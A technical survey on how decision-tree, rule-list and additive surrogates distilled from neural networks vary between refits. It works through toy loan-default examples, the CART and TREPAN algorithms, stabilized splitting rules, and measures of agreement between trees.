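# Statistical instability of decision-tree, rule and additive surrogates distilled from neural networks

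## Copying a neural network into a tree, rule list or additive model

Model distillation means fitting one model to the outputs of another. It was first used to save computation, by replacing a large, slow model with a small, fast one trained to reproduce its predictions. In interpretable machine learning, analysts use it to study neural networks. Nobody can read a trained network's numerical weights, so analysts fit a readable model, such as a decision tree, to the network's outputs and study that model instead. Researchers call the network the teacher and the readable model the student, or surrogate.

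The fitted tree depends partly on chance. If the analyst fits a new tree to a fresh set of the network's outputs (a refit), it may split first on a different feature, even though it matches the network as closely as the first tree did. An auditor who concluded from the first tree that the network relies mainly on income would then have drawn a different conclusion from the second, although the network had not changed.

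### From network to student

The analyst first trains the network on real data and does not change it afterwards. The analyst then collects inputs for the network to label. These can be real records, but those are usually few, and the network can label any number of artificial ones. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) recommends labelling artificial inputs because decision trees use data inefficiently and a larger labelled set compensates. One of many ways to generate such inputs, used in *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018), is to add a little Gaussian noise to each number in the observed records and occasionally change a category to a neighbouring one, so that the artificial records stay close to real ones.

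The analyst then records the network's output on each generated input as that input's pseudo-label. The inputs and their pseudo-labels together form the pseudo-sample. A pseudo-label can be the network's probability for each class, the most probable class, or a class drawn at random according to those probabilities. This choice changes the student, as the example below shows.

After fitting the student to the pseudo-sample, the analyst checks its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the teacher on a stated distribution of inputs. In *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) the error of a student $g$ against a teacher $f$ is the chance that their answers differ on a random input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Fidelity is one minus this error:

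$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x) = g(x)\big).$$

For numerical outputs analysts use squared error or $R^2$ (the share of variance that the student reproduces) instead.

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on the real costs, and an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to those costs reached 0.78. A linear student predicted the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the real costs, which is worse than the ordinary regression.

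### One toy network, three students

Suppose a bank's network estimates the probability that an applicant will default on a loan, and that it takes only two yes/no features. Its outputs, with those of an additive student explained below, are:

| Missed a payment | Low income | Network | Additive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 0.60 | 0.65 |
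| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on single features, with an output at each end point, or leaf. One tree that copies this network tests first for a missed payment and then, on both branches, for low income. Its four leaves hold the four probabilities. For a numerical feature, the test uses a threshold, such as income below 30,000.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. Here it would read: if the applicant missed a payment and has a low income, 0.90; otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment, 0.60; otherwise, if income is low, 0.20; otherwise, 0.10. This is a falling rule list because the risk drops from each rule to the next. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) examine falling rule lists as one type of student in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, and note their use in medicine,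 where clinicians want to identify the highest-risk patients first.

An additive model gives each feature its own contribution and adds the contributions up:

$$\hat{F}(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i).$$

The additive model that best fits the toy network in squared error, with equal weight on the four rows, has a baseline $h_0$ of 0.45. A missed payment adds 0.30 and its absence subtracts 0.30; for low income, the amount is 0.10. The model is off by 0.05 on every row because low income raises the network's predicted risk by 0.10 for applicants with no missed payment and by 0.30 for the others, and a sum of separate contributions cannot express this interaction.

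The contribution $h_i$ of a numerical feature is a curve called the shape function. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such curves to fully connected networks, using squared error on the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. In one test they trained a network on pneumonia records whose continuous measurements they had binned. The student was given only the original, unbinned measurements, but its curves still showed the bins. An additive student can therefore reveal a property of the network that is not present in the student's own inputs.

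### How a tree grows

Finding the best possible tree for a data set is computationally intractable in general, so practical algorithms are greedy (scikit-learn user guide, *Decision Trees*). The standard one, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), tries every feature and every threshold at each node, keeps the split with the best score, and repeats the search inside each of the two parts. It never revises an earlier split.

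The usual score for classification is the Gini index. For a node in which class $k$ makes up a proportion $p_k$ of the cases,

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The Gini index of a node is the chance that two cases picked at random from it (with replacement) belong to different classes. It is zero when the node holds a single class. CART picks the split that gives the lowest average Gini index across the two parts, weighting each part by its share of the cases.

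The earlier toy network's probabilities serve as pseudo-labels, and each row holds a quarter of the generated applicants. The average probability of default is 0.45, so the Gini index before any split is $1 - 0.45^2 - 0.55^2 = 0.495$.

- Splitting on missed payments gives two halves with average probabilities 0.15 and 0.75. Their indices are 0.255 and 0.375, the mean is 0.315, and the split has removed 0.180.
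- Splitting on income gives averages of 0.35 and 0.55, indices of 0.455 and 0.495, a mean of 0.475, and a reduction of only 0.020.

Missed payments win by a factor of nine. (Scikit-learn's tree classifier accepts class labels only, so an analyst with probabilities can fit a regression tree to them. With two classes the reduction in squared error is exactly half the reduction in the Gini index, and the same split wins.)

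If we replace each probability with the most probable class, the first two rows become "no default" and the last two "default". CART splits once on missed payments and stops, because each side then contains a single class. The tree agrees with the network's decision on every applicant, but it no longer uses income.

### TREPAN

Tree extraction from neural networks goes back to 1996, when Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They started from a weakness of ordinary tree growing. Each split divides the data, so very few examples are left for choosing the splits near the bottom. A trained network removes that limit because it can label new examples on demand.

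TREPAN uses at least 1,000 instances to choose each split. If fewer training examples reach a node, it generates more that satisfy the tests on the path from the root, and the network labels them. It draws each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, so a generated record can combine values that never occur together in reality. TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order, always expanding the node with the largest expected gain in fidelity. It estimates this gain as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. TREPAN's splits can take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions", which is harder to read than a single threshold but more compact.

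Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, using networks with at most one hidden layer and capping the trees at 15 internal nodes. Fidelity on test data ranged from 85.7% for recognizing promoters in DNA to 95.9% for congressional voting records. The trees also predicted more accurately than trees grown directly on the data. On heart disease, the networks were 84.5% accurate, the TREPAN trees 81.8%, and trees from the standard C4.5 algorithm 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy, fidelity and size, but not whether a second run on the same network would grow the same tree. They also chose the setting of 1,000 instances without testing whether it was enough to make the choice of split stable.

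### Where chance enters

Five things can differ between one student and the next. In the order in which an analyst would meet them, working back from the student to the data behind the network, they are:

1. **The generated inputs.** A second pseudo-sample contains other applicants in slightly different proportions, so every candidate split gets a slightly different score. This matters most when two splits score almost the same.
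2. **Class labels drawn from probabilities.** Take one applicant from each row of the toy table and draw a class for each. Counting through the sixteen possible outcomes gives a 39% chance that missed payments make the better split, a 7% chance that income does, a 50% chance of an exact tie, and a 4% chance that all four labels agree and leave nothing to split. With thousands of applicants the draws average out and missed payments win almost every time.
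3. **The student's own seed.** According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier*, the documentation of its tree classifier, the software shuffles the features at every split and picks at random among splits that improve the score equally, unless the user fixes the seed.
4. **The teacher's training seed.** Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so another seed gives another network.
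5. **The teacher's training data.** Another sample of records would also have given another network. The records can enter a second time, because a generator that adds noise to real records depends on which records it has.

If the teacher is fixed and returns exact probabilities, the label draws, the training seed and the training data no longer cause instability, which leaves the generated inputs and the student's seed. The student's seed has little effect because exact ties are rare among probabilities with many decimals, although two features that divide the pseudo-sample identically will always tie. The generated inputs are therefore the main source of instability. They stop mattering if the analyst can query every possible input, as in the toy example, but twenty yes/no features already allow about a million combinations, and continuous features make a complete list impossible.

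Zhou and colleagues (2022) call the variation that persists under a fixed teacher "Monte Carlo variability" and note that a large enough pseudo-sample can control it. According to them, only more training data reduces uncertainty in the teacher. Below, "fitting variance" means differences among students of one fixed teacher, and "network variance" means differences that come from retraining the teacher.

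### Replacing a network and explaining it

Whether the student's instability is a problem depends on how the student is used. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distinguish two uses. If the tree replaces the teacher, it can fairly be presented as the explanation of the predictions, even if its structure is partly due to chance, because the tree makes those predictions. If the tree is meant to reveal something about the teacher, it has to be reproducible, because otherwise a reader cannot tell which splits reflect the teacher and which reflect the particular pseudo-sample.

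Instability is harmless in the depression-screening example. The teacher was a random forest (an average of many randomized trees) trained on an 88-item questionnaire, and the student was a tree that needs at most five questions and matches the forest's predictions about 90% of the time. A clinic can use that tree even if another run would have picked a different fourth question.

A tree can outperform the network it was copied from and still be a doubtful account of it. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to switch connections in a simulated power grid and copied it into a tree with 100 leaves. For each grid state they drew three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same state could enter the pseudo-sample with conflicting labels. The tree agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3% of test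 states. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with the network's 37. However, the network depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mostly on which elements were connected to which busbar.

Reproducibility is necessary here but not sufficient. The one-split tree fitted to the toy network's most probable classes would be the same on practically every refit, but it would omit the influence of income every time.

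### Why high fidelity leaves the choice open

A student can have very high fidelity without having found the network's structure. For the toy network, a tree that tests income first and missed payments second has the same four leaves, with the same four probabilities, as the tree described earlier. Both trees have perfect fidelity, but they test the features in a different order. Two imperfect students can also differ in their predictions, on up to 10% of inputs if each differs from the teacher on 5%.

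The same thing happens with models fitted to ordinary data, where many models predict almost equally well while relying on different features and structures. Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe this in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* as the Rashomon effect, a name given by the statistician Leo Breiman.

The clearest demonstration in distillation used a random forest as the teacher. In simulations for the 2018 paper, Zhou and colleagues grew 100 trees from one fixed forest at each of three limits on the pseudo-sample, from 10,000 to a million inputs per node. Average agreement with the forest was around 95% and barely changed as the limit rose, but the number of different tree structures fell sharply, to just one at a million inputs. Fidelity therefore did not reflect how unstable the trees were at the smaller limits.

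The argument doesn't require the teacher to be a forest, since the student is fitted only to the teacher's outputs. The journal version, *Approximation trees*, also tests a neural network with one hidden layer of five units, trained to classify breast cancer cases. Refits again produced several different trees, but fewer when the limit rose from 5,000 to 50,000 inputs. This is some evidence that the result carries over to neural networks, but the network was tiny and the task so easy that most of the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

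## Why small changes in the data produce a different tree

A new pseudo-sample usually changes the score of each candidate split only a little, but CART uses only the split with the best score. If the two best candidates have similar scores, a slight change can replace one feature with another, and the splits below that point then change too.

### How a near tie flips

Suppose two features compete for the first split, and on an unlimited pseudo-sample the better one would score 0.01 higher. On a finite pseudo-sample the analyst has only an estimate of that gap, which is an average over the generated points. Each point favours one split or the other by some amount. If those amounts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate from $n$ points has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the wrong split wins whenever the estimate falls below zero:

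$$\Pr(\text{wrong split}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.01\sqrt{n}}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 1,000 points the standard error is 0.016, which is larger than the gap itself, and the wrong split wins about 26% of the time. At 10,000 points it wins about 2% of the time. Two refits disagree when exactly one of them picks the wrong split, which happens in about 39% of pairs at 1,000 points and 4% at 10,000.

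So whether a gap counts as a near tie depends on the size of the pseudo-sample, and more queries will eventually settle it. With an exact tie, the chosen split keeps jumping among equally good ones however many points the analyst generates, which Lu and Lee (2022) call "split oscillation" in *Distillation Decision Tree*. For example, if a network's predicted risk peaks in middle age and falls off symmetrically on both sides, a low age threshold and its mirror image score exactly the same.

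### Correlated features and exact pseudo-labels

Correlated features produce near ties because they sort the inputs in almost the same way. Suppose the best threshold on income and the best threshold on rent send 95% of applicants to the same side. Those applicants contribute almost equally to both scores, so only the other 5% can separate the two splits, and a pseudo-sample of 10,000 contains only about 500 applicants who bear on the choice. More generally, if the two splits disagree on a share $q$ of the inputs, the gap divided by its standard error is roughly

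$$\sqrt{nq}\;\frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

where $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score difference among the inputs on which they disagree. Halving $q$ has the same effect as halving the pseudo-sample.

This can happen even if the network uses only income, because rent still splits the pseudo-sample almost as well, and some refits will put rent at the top of the tree. TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, which breaks the correlation between income and rent, so rent no longer stands in for income at the root. Zhou and colleagues instead add noise to real records, which keeps most of the near ties.

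Exact pseudo-labels greatly reduce this instability but don't remove it. In the toy network, an applicant's squared error is on average 0.08 smaller after a split on missed payments than after a split on income. With the network's exact probabilities as pseudo-labels, this difference ranges from 0.04 to 0.12 across the four kinds of applicant, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the pseudo-labels are instead classes drawn at random from those probabilities, the standard deviation is 0.27. The random draws account for almost 99% of the variance, and an analyst who used random labels would need about 70 times as many applicants for the same precision.

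The rest comes from the changing mix of generated inputs. This part is smaller in the toy example than it usually is, because the network's output varies little within each half of the missed-payments split. The output of a network with many continuous inputs normally varies much more on each side of any single split.

### One flip changes the splits below it

At 10,000 points, two refits in the example agree on the split about 95% of the time. Suppose every split in a tree repeats with that probability, given that the splits above it have repeated. A full tree with three levels has 7 splits, so the whole tree repeats with probability $0.95^7$, or about 70%. A full tree with five levels has 31 splits, and the probability drops to about 20%. For the larger tree to repeat in full 95% of the time, each split would have to repeat about 99.8% of the time.

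A different split at the bottom of the tree changes only that node, but a different split at the root sends a different set of points down each branch. The algorithm then chooses all the remaining splits on different data, so any of them may change too.

Lower splits can also change when the root still uses the same feature. Lu and Lee describe a tree as a set of dependency chains, in which each split depends on the region the algorithm searches, and the splits above determine that region. Suppose the root threshold on income is 30,000 in one refit and 31,000 in the next. Applicants with incomes between the two figures move to the other branch. This slightly shifts the scores in both branches and the next thresholds, and further down, a near tie can resolve in favor of another feature. Lu and Lee conclude from how the algorithm works that variance grows rapidly with depth, but they do not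 measure the growth separately. Their reasoning holds for any teacher, including neural networks, because it concerns only how the tree divides the pseudo-sample. Their remedy is to refit each split many times before settling on it.

### Fewer points at every level

Assuming that every split repeats equally often overstates how often the deeper ones do. If an analyst generates one pseudo-sample at the start and each split divides it evenly, the number of points per node halves at every level. The table shows the same near tie (a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.5) at successive levels of a tree that starts with 10,000 points.

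| Level | Splits at this level | Points per node | Wrong split wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 5,000 | 8% |
| 3 | 4 | 2,500 | 16% |
| 4 | 8 | 1,250 | 24% |
| 5 | 16 | 625 | 31% |

If every node had a near tie of this size, all 7 splits in the first three levels would be correct about 42% of the time, and all 31 splits about once in 8,000 attempts. Real trees should do better, since many nodes have one clearly best split. Still, the table shows why an analyst should trust the top of a tree more than the bottom.

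TREPAN partly relieves this shortage by requiring at least 1,000 instances per split, which stops the error from growing with depth. But for a near tie like the one in the table, the error is still 26% at any node with only 1,000 instances.

### Breiman's account, and averaging as a cure

Statisticians knew about this problem before anyone studied it in distillation. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. He classed CART, neural networks and subset selection (linear regression that keeps only some of the features) as unstable. He classed nearest-neighbour prediction and ridge regression, which keeps every feature and shrinks the coefficients, as stable.

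Subset selection is discontinuous, so a small change in the data can affect it much more than ridge regression. When the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, subset selection keeps a coefficient $b$ if its size exceeds a cutoff $\lambda$ and otherwise sets it to zero, while ridge regression replaces it with $b/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda = 1$ and a small change in the data moves $b$ from 1.01 to 0.99, subset selection changes the coefficient from 1.01 to 0, while ridge regression changes it from 0.505 to 0.495. Choosing a split in CART resembles subset selection because a feature is either used at a node or not.

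Breiman himself was concerned with accuracy. An analyst who chooses among candidate models without unlimited test data will sometimes choose badly, and he showed that this reduces accuracy more when the procedure is unstable. In the uncorrelated case, the expected loss for ridge regression stays bounded as the number of features grows, but for subset selection it grows roughly as the cube root of that number.

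The cure was to perturb the data many times, fit a model each time and average the results. The best-known version is bagging, which Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, tested on trees. Each tree gets a bootstrap sample, meaning as many cases as the original data, drawn with replacement. The trees then vote on a class or average their numerical predictions. Averaging works because of a short piece of algebra. Let $\varphi$ be the prediction of one tree at a given input, $\bar\varphi$ the average over all the trees that different data sets would have produced, and $y$ the true value. Then

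$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\varphi)^2\big] = (y-\bar\varphi)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\varphi).$$

A single tree pays for its variance and the average does not. (Bootstrap samples only imitate new data sets, so in practice bagging removes part of the variance.)

Breiman trained his trees on real or simulated data, without a teacher network. Bagging cut their classification errors by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set, and their squared errors in regression by 21% to 46%. On one simulated problem where the lowest achievable error is 14%, bagging 50 trees reduced the error from 29.1% for a single tree to 19.3%, and ten trees were enough for most of that reduction. Bagging did not improve nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are stable, on the six data sets where Breiman tried them.

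The algebra also applies to students of a neural network, and it works even better there because the analyst can draw new pseudo-samples instead of imitating them with the bootstrap. But averaging stabilizes only the predictions. Breiman acknowledged that bagging trees sacrifices "a simple and interpretable structure", which defeats the purpose for an analyst who wants to explain a network. Fifty averaged trees are about as hard to read as the network, which the analyst already has and can use without any approximation error. In the paper on instability, Breiman left open whether a more stable single-tree version of CART exists.

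### Steadier splitting rules

Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, aim to reduce average sensitivity, which is the distance between the original tree and the tree regrown after removing one data point, averaged over all the points. At each node, their algorithm picks a split at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the split's score, rather than always taking the highest-scoring split. A larger tolerance for lost accuracy, $\varepsilon$, gives a smaller $\lambda$ and makes the probabilities more even.

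In Hara and Yoshida's example, two splits score 90 and 89, and removing some data changes the scores to 85 and 86. A greedy algorithm always switches from the first split to the second. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the graded rule picks the first split with probability 52% before the removal and 48% after it. The probabilities barely change, but a fresh random draw could still give a different split. Hara and Yoshida therefore reuse the same random numbers in both runs, so that a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice the same.

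Hara and Yoshida tested the method on trees fitted directly to real data, without a teacher. On a breast cancer data set, they regrew the tree 100 times, each time removing a random 10% of the training sample. The most common greedy tree appeared 10 times, and the most common stabilized tree, grown with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, appeared 72 times. Sensitivity began to fall only once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.1. Training accuracy began to fall at the same point, although test accuracy did not always follow. The exception was a data set with trees ten levels deep grown on 1,000 points, where the greedy trees tended to be both less stable and less accurate than the stabilized ones. They suspect that so few points reached the deep nodes that the greedy rule was fitting noise.

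It is doubtful how much of this carries over to distillation. An analyst can apply the rule to a network's pseudo-labels, but a refit replaces every point in the pseudo-sample. The theoretical bound grows in proportion to the number of points removed, so it is uninformative for a completely new sample. The dependence on shared random numbers is a more serious problem. If two splits are nearly tied, the seed determines which one the reader sees, and a reader who takes that split as a fact about the network is still mistaken.

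Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees*, address a different weakness that affects thresholds. A threshold near the end of a feature's range cuts off only a few points, whose average can differ sharply from the average of the rest by chance. A search over hundreds of thresholds tends to find such cuts. CART minimizes the sum of the squared errors in the two parts, whereas Zhang and Luo minimize the larger of the two errors. A cut that isolates a few points leaves nearly all the error on the other side, so it scores badly under their rule.

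In one experiment, CART and the minimax rule each split 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 points of pure noise. When the noise was very heavy-tailed, CART cut off a tiny group almost every time, while the minimax rule split much closer to the middle. In a second experiment, each rule grew trees on ten noisy training sets of 100 points from a sine curve. At a depth of five, the average squared error on test data was 0.40 for CART and 0.20 for the minimax trees.

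These trees also had no teacher, and Zhang and Luo measured balance and error but did not check whether refits share a structure. Their rule still compares features by their scores, so a small change in the data can still reverse a near tie between income and rent. A variant that takes the features in a fixed order avoids such flips, but only because the order then does not reflect the network. Exact pseudo-labels should also reduce the problem the rule was designed to solve, but not eliminate it, because when the search tries a feature that the network ignores, variation caused by the other features looks just like noise.

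An analyst can also keep the usual score and wait for stronger evidence before committing to a split. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) does this for Hoeffding trees, which grow as data arrive and split a node once one candidate is far enough ahead. On data generated by a random tree with eight leaves, the standard method made many more splits than the corrected versions, and its accuracy collapsed repeatedly even though the generating tree never changed. The corrected versions improved steadily, but one of them split so late that its predictions suffered. The experiment measured error and had no neural teacher. The idea still suits distillation, where an analyst can keep querying the network until one split is clearly best but needs a test that allows for repeated checking.

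The choice of score makes some difference. Entropy, the main alternative to the Gini index, becomes infinitely steep as a class probability approaches zero, so small changes in the frequency of a rare class affect it more. The effect is modest. With two classes, a rise from 1% to 2% in the rarer one raises entropy by 6% of its maximum and the Gini index by 4% of its own. The difference could matter for a network whose probabilities mostly lie near 0 or 1.

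Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, compared Gini and entropy on 127 data sets, mostly from software engineering, growing 20 trees with different seeds for each setting. Gini gave more consistent predictions than entropy with no loss of quality. They also varied the minimum number of cases in a leaf from 1 to 9. Trees with smaller leaves found better solutions but were less stable, and three cases per leaf was the best compromise. They then changed four settings together, replacing entropy with Gini, raising the minimum leaf size from two cases to three, labelling 50 cases instead of 20, and choosing which cases to label in a different way. The share of test cases on which all 20 trees roughly agreed rose from 2.9% to 13.7%. The combined figure does not show how much of that rise is due to Gini or to leaf size.

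The structure of the trees remained as varied as before. Rayegan and colleagues conclude that structural instability is largely irreducible and need not be fixed, since only the recommendations matter to them. Neither point transfers well to explaining a network, where the analyst wants to read the structure. They attribute the irreducible part to noisy data and scarce labels, but a fixed network always gives the same answer for the same input and can label millions of inputs. The students of Zhou and colleagues' forest converged on a single structure at a million inputs per node, which suggests that much of the variation does go away.

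### Are globally optimal trees steadier?

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, report that optimal trees, which are found by searching over whole trees, are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. They attribute this instability to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models score almost equally well. Searching over whole trees does not reduce the number of such models.

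*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) gives reasons why optimizing a whole tree could make it either more or less stable than growing it greedily. An optimized tree may include a split that is not the best at its own node, which makes it less sensitive to some accidents of the sample. But the optimization also considers far more candidate trees, which gives it more chances to fit such accidents. The tests used trees that predict the time until an event such as death, trained without a teacher network. With more than 1,000 training cases, the optimized trees were slightly more similar to one another than trees from two greedy algorithms were. On small samples, stability alone was a poor measure of a tree's quality, because trees grown on 100 or 200 cases were more stable but less accurate than trees grown on 500.

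Global search can even make a student tree less stable. The toy network has two perfect trees, which differ only in the feature they test first. Greedy search has a clear winner, but the two trees tie exactly in a global search, so which one it returns depends on an arbitrary detail of the software.

Greedy trees also stabilize as data accumulate. In experiments on synthetic data, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that depth-limited CART stopped changing its features and thresholds beyond some sample size but remained less accurate than an optimal tree. An analyst who can query the network can generate enough data to reach that point, and may then have a repeatable tree that copies the network less closely than the best tree of the same depth would.

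## How to measure whether two trees or rule sets agree

Whether two refits agree depends on what counts as a difference. If the root threshold on income moves from 30,000 to 31,000, the printed tree changes but few predictions do. If rent replaces income at the root, the predictions may also barely change, but a reader will draw a different conclusion about the network. Some measures compare only predictions and others compare trees path by path, so the same pair can score perfectly on one measure and zero on another.

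### Agreement in predictions

The coarsest measure, which Schaffer introduced in 1992 as "agreement", ignores structure. Turney (1995) used it to quantify stability in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*. Turney had worked with engineers who used decision trees to find out why a manufacturing process had low yields. They had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, so when different batches of data produced radically different trees, they lost confidence in all the trees, even though the trees predicted well.

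The agreement of two classifiers is the chance that they put a random input in the same class:

$$\text{agree}(f_1,f_2)=\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim D}\big(f_1(x)=f_2(x)\big).$$

This is the formula for fidelity with a second student in place of the teacher. Turney defines the stability of a learning procedure as the average agreement between classifiers fitted to two independent samples. Agreement is cheap to estimate, since it needs no further queries to the network, and with 10,000 test inputs the standard error for one pair of students is at most half a percentage point. (For students that output probabilities, an analyst can use the mean squared difference instead.)

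Two students that each match the network on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 10%, so prediction agreement adds little information when fidelity is high. It also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a network approves 90% of applicants, two students that independently approved 90% at random would agree 82% of the time.

Measured agreement depends heavily on the inputs used to compare the trees. Suppose two trees each make one split at 0.5, but on different features, both scaled from 0 to 1. The second feature equals the first plus a random error of up to 0.02 in either direction. If the first feature is spread evenly, the trees disagree on only about 1% of realistic inputs. If the analyst draws the two features independently, they disagree on half. Turney preferred the second kind of test, with inputs drawn uniformly from all possible combinations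 of feature values, because it reveals that the trees rely on different features. But many of those combinations may never occur, so low agreement on them doesn't mean that a user of the student would notice if one tree replaced the other. It seems best to report both figures.

### Agreement on regions

Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, ask whether two trees also reach a prediction for the same reasons. They grew their trees directly on labelled data, without a teacher. In their example, they grew one tree from 106 medical cases and another after adding a single case. The second tree had nearly twice as many tests and shared only one root-to-leaf path with the first.

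Region stability is the share of inputs that land in equivalent leaves of the two trees. Two leaves are equivalent if their paths apply the same set of tests, in any order, and they predict the same class. If the trees have only one leaf in common and 5 of 100 test inputs land in it, region stability is 0.05, no matter how often the trees predict the same class for the other 95. Two older measures give the lowest possible score whenever the roots differ, even if the trees are otherwise alike, but region stability does not.

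Refitted trees rarely split a continuous feature at exactly the same threshold, so Dwyer and Holte allow a tolerance, stated as a percentage of the feature's range. If two one-split trees have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 and the inputs are spread evenly, region stability rises from 0 at a tolerance of 5% to 90% at a tolerance of 10%. Dwyer and Holte sensibly computed their scores at tolerances of 0, 5 and 10%.

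*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) uses the Rand index, from cluster analysis, to compare trees' regions without looking at the tests that define them. The index is the share of all pairs of inputs for which two trees agree on whether the two inputs belong in the same leaf. The paper takes identical regions to imply identical interpretations, which is doubtful when features are correlated. The two near-copy trees above have a Rand index of about 98%, although one uses, say, income and the other rent.

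The Rand index also rises with the number of leaves. Two unrelated partitions into four equal regions score 62.5% on average, and two into sixteen equal regions score 88%. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compared only trees with equal numbers of leaves, and reported the spread in leaf counts separately. Under this restriction, an algorithm whose trees vary widely in size is judged only on the pairs with equal leaf counts.

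Their students were trees with a linear model in each leaf, grown by four algorithms called SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. The teachers were correctly specified linear or additive models and XGBoost, a sum of many small trees, so there was no neural network. In each of 100 runs they simulated new data, giving 4,950 pairs of trees to compare. No algorithm was steadiest throughout:

- Where two numerical features interacted smoothly and XGBoost was the teacher, MOB and CTree gave more similar regions than SLIM and GUIDE when the trees had few leaves. The advantage faded as the trees grew, and did not appear with the linear teacher. At settings that gave all four algorithms roughly similar average sizes, SLIM's trees had between 8 and 17 leaves and MOB's between 11 and 15.
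- Where the interactions split the data into four distinct groups, SLIM and GUIDE found four leaves every time with XGBoost as the teacher, while the leaf counts of MOB and CTree varied strongly.
- In a mixture of the two settings, MOB and CTree were again steadier on average among trees of equal size.

Each run used new training data, so these differences combine fitting variance with variation in the teacher. Separating the two requires comparing students of the same teacher as well as students of different teachers. The method would work unchanged for a neural teacher, but the ranking of the algorithms may not carry over, because it depended heavily on the kind of interaction.

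### Overlap in the features used

A reader who mainly wants to know which inputs matter to the network can compare the sets of features the trees use. The usual score is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features that both trees use divided by the number that at least one uses.

The Jaccard coefficient needs a chance baseline. If there are ten features and each tree uses five picked at random, the average coefficient is 0.35. Two trees that share three of their five features score 3/7, or 0.43, which is only slightly above chance. With 100 features, the baseline for two random sets of five drops to 0.03, and the same 0.43 would be strong evidence of agreement. Another option is to write each tree's features as a row of zeros and ones and take Pearson's correlation between the two rows. The correlation averages zero for random sets, and it is 0.2 for the two trees in the ten-feature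 example that share three features. It is undefined if either tree uses every feature or none.

Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, applied both scores to decision trees, rule-based classifiers and linear models. They used ten public data sets with 208 to 581,012 cases. For each combination of algorithm and data preparation, they fitted 50 models by repeating ten-fold cross-validation five times. The models learned from real labels, without a teacher.

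Guidotti and Ruggieri found that linear models used the most consistent features and decision trees the least consistent. The ranking by predictive performance was roughly the reverse, with trees and rules ahead of linear models. Selecting features before fitting made models more stable. They also warn against judging stability by the number of features, which can stay constant while the features change.

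Linear models ranked first partly because of how stability was measured. Ordinary and ridge regression give almost every feature a non-zero coefficient, so the set of features they use can change little. When Guidotti and Ruggieri instead used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, to compare how the models ordered features by coefficient size, lasso regression (which drops weak features) was generally more stable than ridge.

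Another reason not to apply their results directly to distillation is that any two of their training sets shared about 90% of their cases, whereas two pseudo-samples usually share none. This made agreement easier to reach in their experiment than it is between refits. On the other hand, a network makes agreement easier by supplying cleaner labels, and as many as the analyst wants. Their recommendation of a "stability impact assessment" does apply to distillation. In this assessment, the analyst checks how such measures vary with the data, the features and the algorithm before relying on a model.

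### Counting structures over many refits

A stricter test is whether two students have the same structure. Zhou and colleagues (2022) put two trees in the same structure class if they use the same feature at every split, even if the thresholds differ. Two falling rule lists are in the same class if they apply the same rules in the same order.

With many refits, the analyst can count how often each structure occurs. If structure $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the refits, there are three useful summaries: the largest share, the chance that two refits match, and the entropy,

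$$\text{match}=\sum_s p_s^2,\qquad H=-\sum_s p_s\log_2 p_s.$$

Entropy is zero if all refits share one structure and one bit if they split evenly between two. The share of the most common structure can mislead on its own. Suppose one structure accounts for half of 100 refits. If the other 50 all share a second structure, two refits match 50% of the time and the entropy is 1 bit. If the other 50 are all different, two refits match only about 25% of the time and the entropy is 3.8 bits.

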